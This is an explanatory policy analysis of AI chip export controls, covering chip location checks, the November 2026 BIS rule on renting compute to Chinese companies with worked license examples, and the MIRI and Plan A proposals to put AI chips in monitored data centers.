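A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so the check can't find chips in transit or in storage. The boxed equipment that worried American officials at Megaspeed's data center could not have responded. Smugglers also have no reason to let their chips respond, and a chip that never responds can still train models unless the manufacturer has designed it to stop.

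Diverted chips would often show up as chips that don't answer the check, so BIS would need a register of where each chip should be and when it should have started answering. Chips can also stop answering for innocent reasons, such as faults. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data center with 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year. If 300 stopped answering in the same week, BIS would have good reason to send someone to check.

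### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

The table compares the main methods using Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, which they first published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in August 2026. They based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test the methods. They reserve "high" for methods that even a well-funded, state-backed group would find hard to evade.

| Method | Main cost | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness |
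|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a chip's reply | Server network | Not invasive | High |
| On-site inspection | Travel and staff time | Invasive | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Installing secure cameras | Relatively invasive, during setup | Medium |
| Guided video tour | Staff time, but no travel | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Random return of chips | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Relatively invasive | High |
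| Audit of an exporter's customer checks | Reviewing documents | Not invasive | Medium |

The high rating for on-site inspection seems generous given the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case. But an inspector could check that a random sample of chips can sign a cryptographic challenge, which a non-working replica couldn't do.

Inspecting by video saves a trip, but video is easier to fake than an in-person visit because AI can now generate a false live feed. Fixed cameras can sign their footage with their own cryptographic keys, and each can be in view of another, which would record any tampering. On a guided video tour, an employee carries a camera through the data center while the auditor chooses which racks to open. The auditor can also ask the employee to hold up a code, which makes it harder to pass off a recording as live.

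In a random return, BIS picks serial numbers from its register and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The owner must use an established carrier such as DHL, which makes it harder to ship chips secretly from China. Staff there check that the chips are genuine and return them. BIS could lend the owner replacements in the meantime.

BIS would not have to recall many chips. If 10 percent of a data center's chips are missing and BIS requests 22 at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is:

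1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 percent

This is true whether the site has 2,000 chips or 100,000, because the chance of detection depends on the share that is missing. Small thefts are harder to catch. If only 1 percent of the chips in a large data center are gone, BIS would have to request about 230 for the same chance of catching the theft. The method therefore suits the large schemes that matter most for training, but embassy staff would still need to recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers.

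Private auditors could carry out the visits and video checks for BIS. This would save BIS staff time, but the data center would still have to let the auditors in. Auditing how an exporter checks its customers is less intrusive but can't show where the chips went after the sale.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining the methods by running timing checks continuously and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also note that nuclear inspections concentrated on particular facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s. Similarly, an inspector in Johor can find that 300 chips are missing but will still need customs records, informants or intelligence to locate them.

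### Nvidia's own software

By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in based on how long the chip took to reply, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it.

On November 30, 2026, three days before Scott approved the bills, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 chips.

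Fleet Intelligence began mainly as a tool for keeping data centers running well. A small program on each server sends Nvidia data on the chips' temperature, power use and faults. It also collects signed measurements from the chips, which Nvidia's servers check every day to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its firmware unaltered. Nvidia offers these signed checks only for Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The service can monitor H100s and H200s, but without them. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service does not explain how the service determines location.

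The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, such as resellers. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for refusing. Nvidia could withhold future chips, which would probably be effective against a company whose business is renting them out but would matter less to a front company that plans to disappear after one large order.

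### Back doors, foreign trust and cost

Foreign buyers may worry that a chip able to report its location can do other things for the American government. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) says Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia whether its software could be used for monitoring, and Nvidia denied having any hidden access. Nvidia has since published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can see what it collects. The company says the program can't change a server's settings.

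A timing check is easy to defend on this point because the chip only has to sign a number. The worry is more reasonable for the stronger mechanisms that the original bill required Commerce to study. If chips could be disabled remotely to stop smuggling, hackers might find a way to disable a hospital's chips, or the US government might do so in a dispute with the hospital's government. The bill requires Commerce to consider whether such mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities.

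Tracking could also make American chips less attractive to honest buyers. The sponsors reply that better checks would let the United States relax other controls and approve larger shipments. Some sellers seem willing to accept that exchange. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, who said the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region". But he also said his company would install Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval. The sponsors' argument is weakened by the original bill, which made tracking compulsory but only asked Commerce to recommend ways to relax the controls.

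The direct costs look modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost the federal government about $12 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Nvidia's new requirement makes it harder for the industry to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for recent chips.

Following up on the results may cost more than collecting them. If a million exported chips failed at the rate in the supercomputer study, about 4,500 would break and stop responding each year. BIS or its auditors would have to distinguish those from smuggled chips, and a smuggler could claim that the missing chips had broken. Requiring owners to hand in broken chips would make that excuse harder to use.

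## The November 2026 rule on renting chips from abroad

Since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license when data centers outside the United States rent out large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries. Location checks can't detect these rentals, because confirming that a chip is in Johor doesn't show whether the company using it is in Shanghai.

### What Chinese companies rented

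BIS long treated such rentals as outside the EAR, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. BIS did warn US persons in an earlier policy statement that they might need a license to help train AI models for companies headquartered in restricted countries. But the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which Moolenaar chairs, wrote in a 2026 report that restrictions on reaching advanced chips through the cloud were "non-existent".

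The committee relays reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was using a company called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia. That project was worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani's hardware before the deal was reportedly worth about $100 million. In H100-equivalents, the cluster comes to:

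36,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 82,000

This cluster is larger than the 50,000 chips that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Malaysia over three years. At 40 percent of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for a frontier model, in about 36 days. By comparison, ByteDance had received about 10,000 H200s in mainland China by August 2026. Megaspeed, which bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia hardware, apparently also served customers in China. These are individual deals, so the total could be considerably higher.

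### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on a bill to close this gap, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control access to chips over a network as it controls exports. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law by November 18, according to WilmerHale. It was not one of the three chip bills in the Senate's defense package, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

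BIS had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. WilmerHale therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the November rule. BIS has tried to avoid the problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental service. A supplier needs a license to ship chips to a data center that will rent them out in the restricted way. If the chips are already there, BIS treats the change in their use as a "transfer (in-country)", which can also require a license.

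That has some basis in the EAR, which already define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. Still, BIS has a stronger legal basis for regulating a new shipment than for regulating a Malaysian company whose chips stay in place. The rule also depends on chips having gone abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia. The House committee had recommended separate restrictions for cloud providers in the United States.

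### How the rule was issued

BIS (2026) announced the rule in a press release dated November 15. The text went on public display the next day, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS is still collecting comments. Shipments already on their way on November 19 have 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

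The press release says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule, which fits the public dispute between Bessent and Lutnick over Megaspeed.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. The change follows an executive order and affects only the wording. An "SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and the rule covers models far less capable than those most people would call superintelligent.

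### The 12 million threshold

The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a license to supply controlled AI chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies headquartered in restricted countries or owned by a parent headquartered there. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the relevant chips. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or 333 B200s (42 of the usual eight-chip servers).

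Whether a rental needs a license under this section depends on how much compute companies from restricted countries can use, not on the size of the data center. A data center with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without this license, but one with 1,000 needs the license to rent out 800.

The threshold is low. WilmerHale notes that the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more than twice as much. A company with 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of peak speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Renting that cluster today would require a license. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can still do research, train small models and run models that are already trained.

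BIS also counts compute across "linked data centers", which are sites connected so they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Without this provision, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of several neighboring buildings and rent them all to the same customer.

### A Malaysian operator with 500 H100s

Suppose a Malaysian company has 1,200 H100s in Johor, all installed before the rule, and rents 500 of them to a company in Shanghai:

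500 × 15,824 ≈ 7.9 million TPP

That is under the threshold, so the new section doesn't require a license. The same 500 chips could require one in a smaller data center because of the headquarters test. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says its 2023 restriction on chips supplied "for" a Chinese company also covers a data center where such a company remotely uses more than 50 percent of the compute. If the Johor site had only 900 chips, the Shanghai company would be using 56 percent of them. On BIS's reading, anyone who knowingly supplied the chips for that arrangement would have needed a license even before November.

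Now suppose the operator with 1,200 chips opens a second site, links it to the first and rents the same customer another 400 H100s there:

900 × 15,824 ≈ 14.2 million TPP

The operator needs a license before it provides the extra compute. If it has to import the 400 chips, the shipment needs a license too, because BIS now restricts exports to Malaysia directly.

The table shows how the answer changes with the arrangement. It assumes that Chinese customers use less than half of each site.

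| H100s rented to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | License needed under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at one site | 7.9 million | No |
| 500 and 400 at linked sites, same customer | 14.2 million | Yes |
| 500 and 400 at sites that are not linked, same customer | 7.9 million and 6.3 million | No |
| 500 and 400 at linked sites, two unrelated customers | 14.2 million if BIS combines them | Unclear |

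*New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, highlights the uncertainty in the last row. How it is resolved matters a lot to a cloud company with dozens of small Chinese customers, each far below the threshold.

The third row suggests that operators can easily comply by disconnecting the sites. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the compute that serves customers from restricted countries from the rest of their compute. With the sites disconnected, the Shanghai company could no longer use all 900 chips for one training run, but it could still run finished models at both sites almost as well as before.

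A Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. It would have 7,000 chips in all, and none of the operators would exceed the threshold. Connecting the chips for a large training run would be slow and might turn the sites into linked data centers. The company wouldn't need to connect them to run finished models.

### Customers of customers

A Chinese company might also try to rent through someone else. The rule covers compute provided "to or for" a company from a restricted country, and BIS interprets that phrase broadly. The rule applies to a data center that rents to a customer from an unrestricted country if that customer trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or just provides models to it.

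That last category could cover a lot of ordinary business. Suppose a start-up in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s from a data center in Johor, trains a translation model and licenses it to a bank in Shanghai. The start-up has no Chinese owners and the bank never uses the chips directly, but on a literal reading the data center is providing compute for the bank. The data center would have to know what its customers sell, and to whom. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new contract terms to get this information.

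Before shipping chips, a supplier must obtain information on how the data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows the chips are for a restricted use. The supplier then needs a license unless it can resolve the doubt some other way.

Before the rule, a seller could generally ship to an Irish data center if nothing about the order looked suspicious. Now, if the data center doesn't answer questions about its customers, that alone is a reason not to ship. Operators should find these questions much harder to ignore, since they may not get their next chips without answering, but the rule won't stop a customer from lying about who owns it.

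Suppliers that ship chips without a license must also warn the recipient that switching them to a restricted use later would require one. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this warning must be in writing. The duty to get that license falls on whoever has the chips at that point, even a company that bought them secondhand.

### Ninety days for existing rentals

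Data centers that were already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and applying by then is not enough. The grace period covers only services that began before the rule was published, so an operator signing a new Chinese customer for 900 H100s in December needs a license first.

BIS says only that those who miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 notes that the rule's text doesn't explain what happens to a data center that applies on time but gets no answer, and WilmerHale could not find the specific prohibition that these licenses would lift. The provision also doesn't define a "significant" volume of compute, though BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

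The threat may still work, because a data center operator has to buy new chips every few years. But it is much weaker against an operator that expects to go out of business without its Chinese customers.

Operators of data centers built mainly for one Chinese company face a worse problem than the deadline, because they may have already broken the 2023 rule as BIS now interprets it. BIS says companies in violation should disclose this voluntarily. The 36,000 B200s could fall into this category, depending on how much of Aolani's capacity ByteDance uses. National Law Review describes BIS's position as retroactive and expects it to surprise many companies in the region. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". BIS's earlier advice that computing services were outside the EAR and its support for a new law are both good evidence for the companies. Katten recommends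 talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything.

### The exception for recommender systems

The rule exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or videos to show people. BIS considers this less of a security threat than training advanced models. The supplier has to tell BIS who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks were done.

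ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommender systems on a huge scale, so the exception could be valuable to them. But the system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, and one that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. A cluster that recommends videos but also trains a chatbot would fail the test. An outsider would struggle to detect the chatbot training, because the same chips can do both jobs and BIS depends on what the supplier and the data center report.

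The exception may not be permanent. Katten points out that the regulation itself exempts these systems, but BIS's introduction says that data centers serving them may continue for 90 days and will then need a license.

### Licenses for five countries

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a license before sending controlled AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries, whatever the chips are for. There is no minimum quantity, so the requirement applies to a university ordering a single server as well as to a cloud company. Legal 500 counts about 45 countries where such a requirement now applies, including the UAE, which has its own list of exempt recipients.

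BIS will review applications case by case. It will consider American security and foreign policy, how effective the country's own export controls are, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to National Law Review (2026). An honest Malaysian buyer could have a harder time getting approval because of its government's record. BIS can add more countries, and it has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

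Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt from this requirement. Microsoft can therefore bring new chips into Johor without waiting for a license, while a Malaysian competitor there can't. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in the region. The supplier has to send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the type and number of chips, their TPP and where they went. The exemption also gives smugglers a reason to set up in the United States, as Hsu did with a shell company in the Texas case, though they would have to hide the real owner from the supplier.

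The exemption does not cover renting, so an American company in Johor still needs a license to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that President Trump has recently talked about restricting American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear whether any policy will follow.

### Where the rule is default-deny

The rule is default-deny in some places and not in others. The table gives the starting position for several transactions involving controlled chips.

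| Transaction | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia | Yes | Case by case |
| Sale to an American-owned data center in Malaysia without large Chinese customers | No, but the supplier reports it | None |
| Sale to an Irish data center without large Chinese customers | No | None |
| Sale to an Irish data center that won't describe its customer checks | Yes, unless the supplier resolves the doubt | Case by case |
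| Rental of more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, using less than half of a site | Yes | Case by case |
| Sale to a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia | Yes | Presumption of denial |

In most of the world, including Ireland, a seller can ship chips without asking BIS as long as the data center gives satisfactory answers about its customers. The rule is default-deny for most buyers in the five countries and for large rentals to Chinese companies, which need BIS's approval first.

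The rule treats the similar cases in the last two rows of the table differently. If ByteDance wants 5,000 B200s for its own data center in Johor, BIS presumes denial. If it rents 5,000 from a Malaysian company that has 20,000, BIS presumes neither approval nor denial. This makes some sense, because the Malaysian company can cut off ByteDance's access and ByteDance can't ship the rented chips to China. But ByteDance could train the same model either way.

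BIS has not said what it will consider when it reviews rental applications. The rule's text allows it to refuse nearly all of them or approve most with conditions. Under case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, it approved 879,868 chips in about six months. If it handles rentals the same way, the rule will give officials a record of who is renting what, without greatly reducing how much is rented.

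### Reactions in Malaysia and the industry

Malaysia has the most to lose in Southeast Asia, according to the Malaysian bank CIMB. Data center and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. In CIMB's worst case, a six-month disruption to data centers and a delay to a quarter of construction would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, a small loss for an economy that grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter.

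Some investors expected worse for individual companies. MN Holdings, one of Malaysia's data center stocks, fell as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

The Malaysian government has not resisted. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centers should comply and that the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also planned to ask Washington how licensing works and what the rule means for services to third parties. His ministry would notify all 117 approved data center projects once it was officially informed of the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). A week later, the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah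 Azizan, told Bloomberg "We will comply", in an interview carried by The Straits Times as *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He played down the effect, saying that the largest cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves.

He may be right about the largest companies, but the Malaysian government can't yet say how much of the rest serves China. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in writing that the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. The ministry plans to make data centers disclose their controlled chips, and a separate data center bill is due in parliament in 2027, after the American deadline.

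Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the ministry's lack of data was understandable because operators had never had to disclose it. Most have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Companies that provide only the building, power and cooling may not know who ultimately uses the chips inside. These operators now have to give their suppliers enough information about customers to satisfy BIS, or they may be unable to buy more chips.

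## Treaty proposals that would send every new chip to a monitored data center

American export controls are meant to keep other countries, especially China, from catching up with American AI developers, so they don't limit how many chips an American company can use at home. Two proposals from outside government would use similar tools to slow AI development everywhere, including in the United States. Both would put nearly all AI chips in declared data centers, registered sites where inspectors can check what the chips are being used for.

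In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the goals people intend, so it could drive humanity extinct. They would keep the halt in place until researchers solve that problem, which might take decades.

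*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty.

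### What the MIRI draft would allow

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the total number of operations anyone may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold for a frontier model. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, so it could not lawfully train a model that large again. People could keep using R1 and other existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because developers get more out of the same number of operations every year.

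To enforce these limits, the coalition has to know where the chips are, so the draft bans keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That is two ordinary eight-chip servers, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By comparison, BIS's November 2026 rule on rentals to Chinese companies starts at about 760 H100s.

Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, has a version of the treaty with notes on each article. The notes suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, then packaging, testing and server assembly. Inspectors could compare the numbers at each stage and notice if a batch of dies left TSMC but never reached the expected packager. Such a system would have made it much harder for Huawei to get millions of TSMC dies through another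 company.

Factories could ship large orders of chips only to declared data centers. A smaller buyer, such as a university, could keep a single eight-chip server on its own site. Governments would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice anyone assembling loose chips into a larger cluster.

Treaty members could sell chips to each other with a presumption of approval. That presumption would not cover chipmaking equipment. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built its own chip plants and then withdrew could keep producing them for much longer.

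Non-members could not buy chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips in member countries, a practice BIS has just restricted for Chinese companies. Treaty inspectors would check how every customer used the chips, so renting to a company from a non-member country would be less risky.

The draft doesn't require governments to take ownership of anything. Large data centers would stay privately owned and in their current locations. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do with rented hardware.

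### How far 16 chips can get

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Suppose someone runs 16 of them at half that speed, which is optimistic but possible:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 125 million seconds, or about four years

The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* give times half as long (7.3 days and two years) because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast.

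The 16-chip limit does little to enforce the lower training limit. Anyone with $500,000 could pass 10²² operations in two weeks without an inspector seeing the chips. MIRI accepts this because it considers training on that scale to pose little risk. The 16-chip limit is meant to make training at the prohibited scale impractical. It does so for a single cluster, which would need four years to reach that scale, most of a chip's useful life.

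An undeclared cluster somewhat over the limit is a harder problem. The table uses the same assumptions about speed and adds the notes' assessment of how hard each size of cluster is to find.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Starting to get difficult |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
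| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy |

A cluster of a few hundred chips is the most worrying because it could reach the prohibited scale within months and might fit in an ordinary office building without drawing attention. A lower limit would not help much, since people who hide 300 chips are already breaking the law.

Someone could also split a large training run among many small sites. This is slow because the sites must exchange results over the internet, but developers have already done it on a modest scale. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, estimates in the Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful run of this kind was about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. If frontier scale means at least 10²⁶ operations, that run used at least 10²³, ten times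 the level at which MIRI would require approval.

### Plan A's registers and off switches

Plan A would not freeze training at a fixed size. The United States and China would agree on a ceiling for how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Companies would go on building data centers and training new models. In return, both governments would need to know where the chips are, and the rules that Alexander summarizes are mostly about that:

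- chip factories, buyers and data centers all register with the government and accept inspections
- a buyer needs government permission before reselling chips
- data centers must have strong protection against cyberattack
- a data center that trains AI must publish basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, and be able to prove what code it is running
- eventually, either the United States or China can halt the chips at any time

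The resale rule would apply at the stage where many chips now disappear. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur and the next buyer would both have to be registered, and inspectors could ask where the reseller's servers went.

The most unusual provision lets each government halt the other's chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes a version in which the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. China puts data centers in Canada under a matching arrangement. If one government catches the other cheating, it can stop sending the messages. The other would presumably do the same in reply, hence the name "mutually assured compute destruction". The technology might not be ready in time, in which case the governments would have to use cruder off switches.

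Export licensing gives the United States most of its leverage before a chip is delivered, but if a chip needs a new message every day or week to keep working, the sender has leverage for as long as the chip is in use. The United States would have to depend on China in the same way, which any president would find hard to accept.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has since suggested an easier start, in which the United States would regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). One such rule would require companies to devote 80 percent of their compute to serving customers, leaving 20 percent for research and development.

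### Finding the chips already sold

Monitoring chip factories doesn't cover the millions of AI chips that companies have already bought. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will remain a danger even as newer and faster chips make them a small part of the world's compute, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. For example, ten thousand hidden H100s can do the same training run in 2030 as in 2026.

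They also reject a voluntary scheme, since China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Governments would instead combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They could also interview the technicians who build data centers. The notes on the book's website suggest that governments could find the largest sites in days or weeks, though moving chips out of smaller ones would take longer. The notes also mention a staged approach, in which sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to be declared within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30, but a government planning to cheat could use those weeks to hide its smaller clusters.

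Public information would not be nearly enough to locate the world's large AI clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 of them worldwide and estimated that the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of those that existed. Governments should do considerably better because they can demand records that researchers can't. They would be able to find most of the big sites using satellites and electricity meters.

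Sales records lead only to the first buyer, so they could miss the chips that a government most needs to find, which are the ones smugglers moved on under false papers. Electricity data would not reveal chips in storage, such as the H200s in Hong Kong.

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval, so the project sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, quotes the estimate.

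These percentages are shares of the whole world's compute, which is partly why they sound small. If China owned a tenth of the total, 1.4 percent would be about a seventh of China's chips. The same comment gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the secret stock. At half speed, that many chips could pass MIRI's prohibited limit in 22 minutes and reach 10²⁶ operations in about a day and a half.

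A member of the Plan A project replied that the 1.5 million figure leaves out the chance that the United States would later discover the secret effort. The main defense of Plan A, though, is that the secret effort would be far behind, because the monitored companies would have most of the world's chips and would keep adding more. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that, by the Plan A project's calculations, a secret effort would need more than a decade to turn its hidden chips into a decisive advantage.

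That defense would not work for MIRI's treaty. If everyone else stopped at 10²⁴ operations, a government with a million hidden chips would soon have the best AI in the world. The treaty therefore needs a much more complete count of existing chips than Plan A does, and neither group has shown that governments could produce one.

### What the inspectors would see

A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act can't show whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues would first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant ways to check remotely how the chips are used. According to the notes on the book's website, developing good versions would take two to five years. Retrofitting existing chips might then take another year or two.

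*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper hosted by MIRI, describes a method that might be ready sooner. Devices on the data center's network record evidence of each calculation, including which hardware did it and when. Trusted computers then repeat some of the calculations. If the chips were answering customers' questions with an approved model, as the company claims, the repeated calculations should give the same answers. To limit leaks and cheating, the system also isolates the data center from outside networks and wipes the chips' memory.

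Friedman doubts that such a system could cover nearly all the world's AI compute within about three years, as Plan A requires. He points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core parts of the work as not started or not on track. His objection seems fair, because Nvidia's location software, a much simpler tool, took about a year to go from a working version to a partly compulsory one.

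Recording what chips do could also let governments read what people ask AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the taps would give officials readable access to nearly all AI traffic. If businesses, engineers and political campaigns rely on AI for most of their work, officials could see most of what they do. Plan A includes a category of consumer AI whose operators keep no records, but caps it at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a weaker guarantee and up to 100 billion with none, so at those limits about one chip in a million would offer full privacy.

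Alexander thinks the fear of surveillance is overblown. He compares the rules to American controls on drugs such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections but most people never notice. He estimates, from his own guess, a chip expert's and an AI model's, that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He adds that almost nobody called BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales dystopian, though it already requires customer checks and laboratory tests.

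The comparison works well for factories and the register of buyers, but it doesn't answer the objection about the taps, because a drug inspector learns how many pills a factory made, not what each patient told the doctor. A reply to the critique, defending the plan, is more persuasive on this point. It concedes that the plan would still work if a much larger share of use were private, and argues that surveillance could be worse if a few companies or one government controlled the most powerful AI. Scher and colleagues defend their treaty in similar terms. But a government could adopt the monitoring without the privacy protections, and neither proposal has a good way to prevent that.

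### Phones, laptops and better algorithms

Neither proposal would require a license for a laptop. MIRI's limit is far above what a household owns, and Plan A covers specialized AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that someone would have to link 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. A government might be able to do that, but it could hardly keep it secret.

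The proposal treats a large increase in consumer hardware production as a risk. If production were heading for about twice its current level, the proposal would either cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or have them redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At present growth rates, production would not reach that level until the mid-2030s.

More efficient training is a bigger threat to both proposals, because it lets people do more with the hardware they already have. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third every year. To keep the same control over what people can build, the 16-chip limit would have to fall just as fast:

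16 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6 H100-equivalents after three years

At that point the treaty would have to cover single chips, and a few years later ordinary computers. The paper expresses doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and says it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

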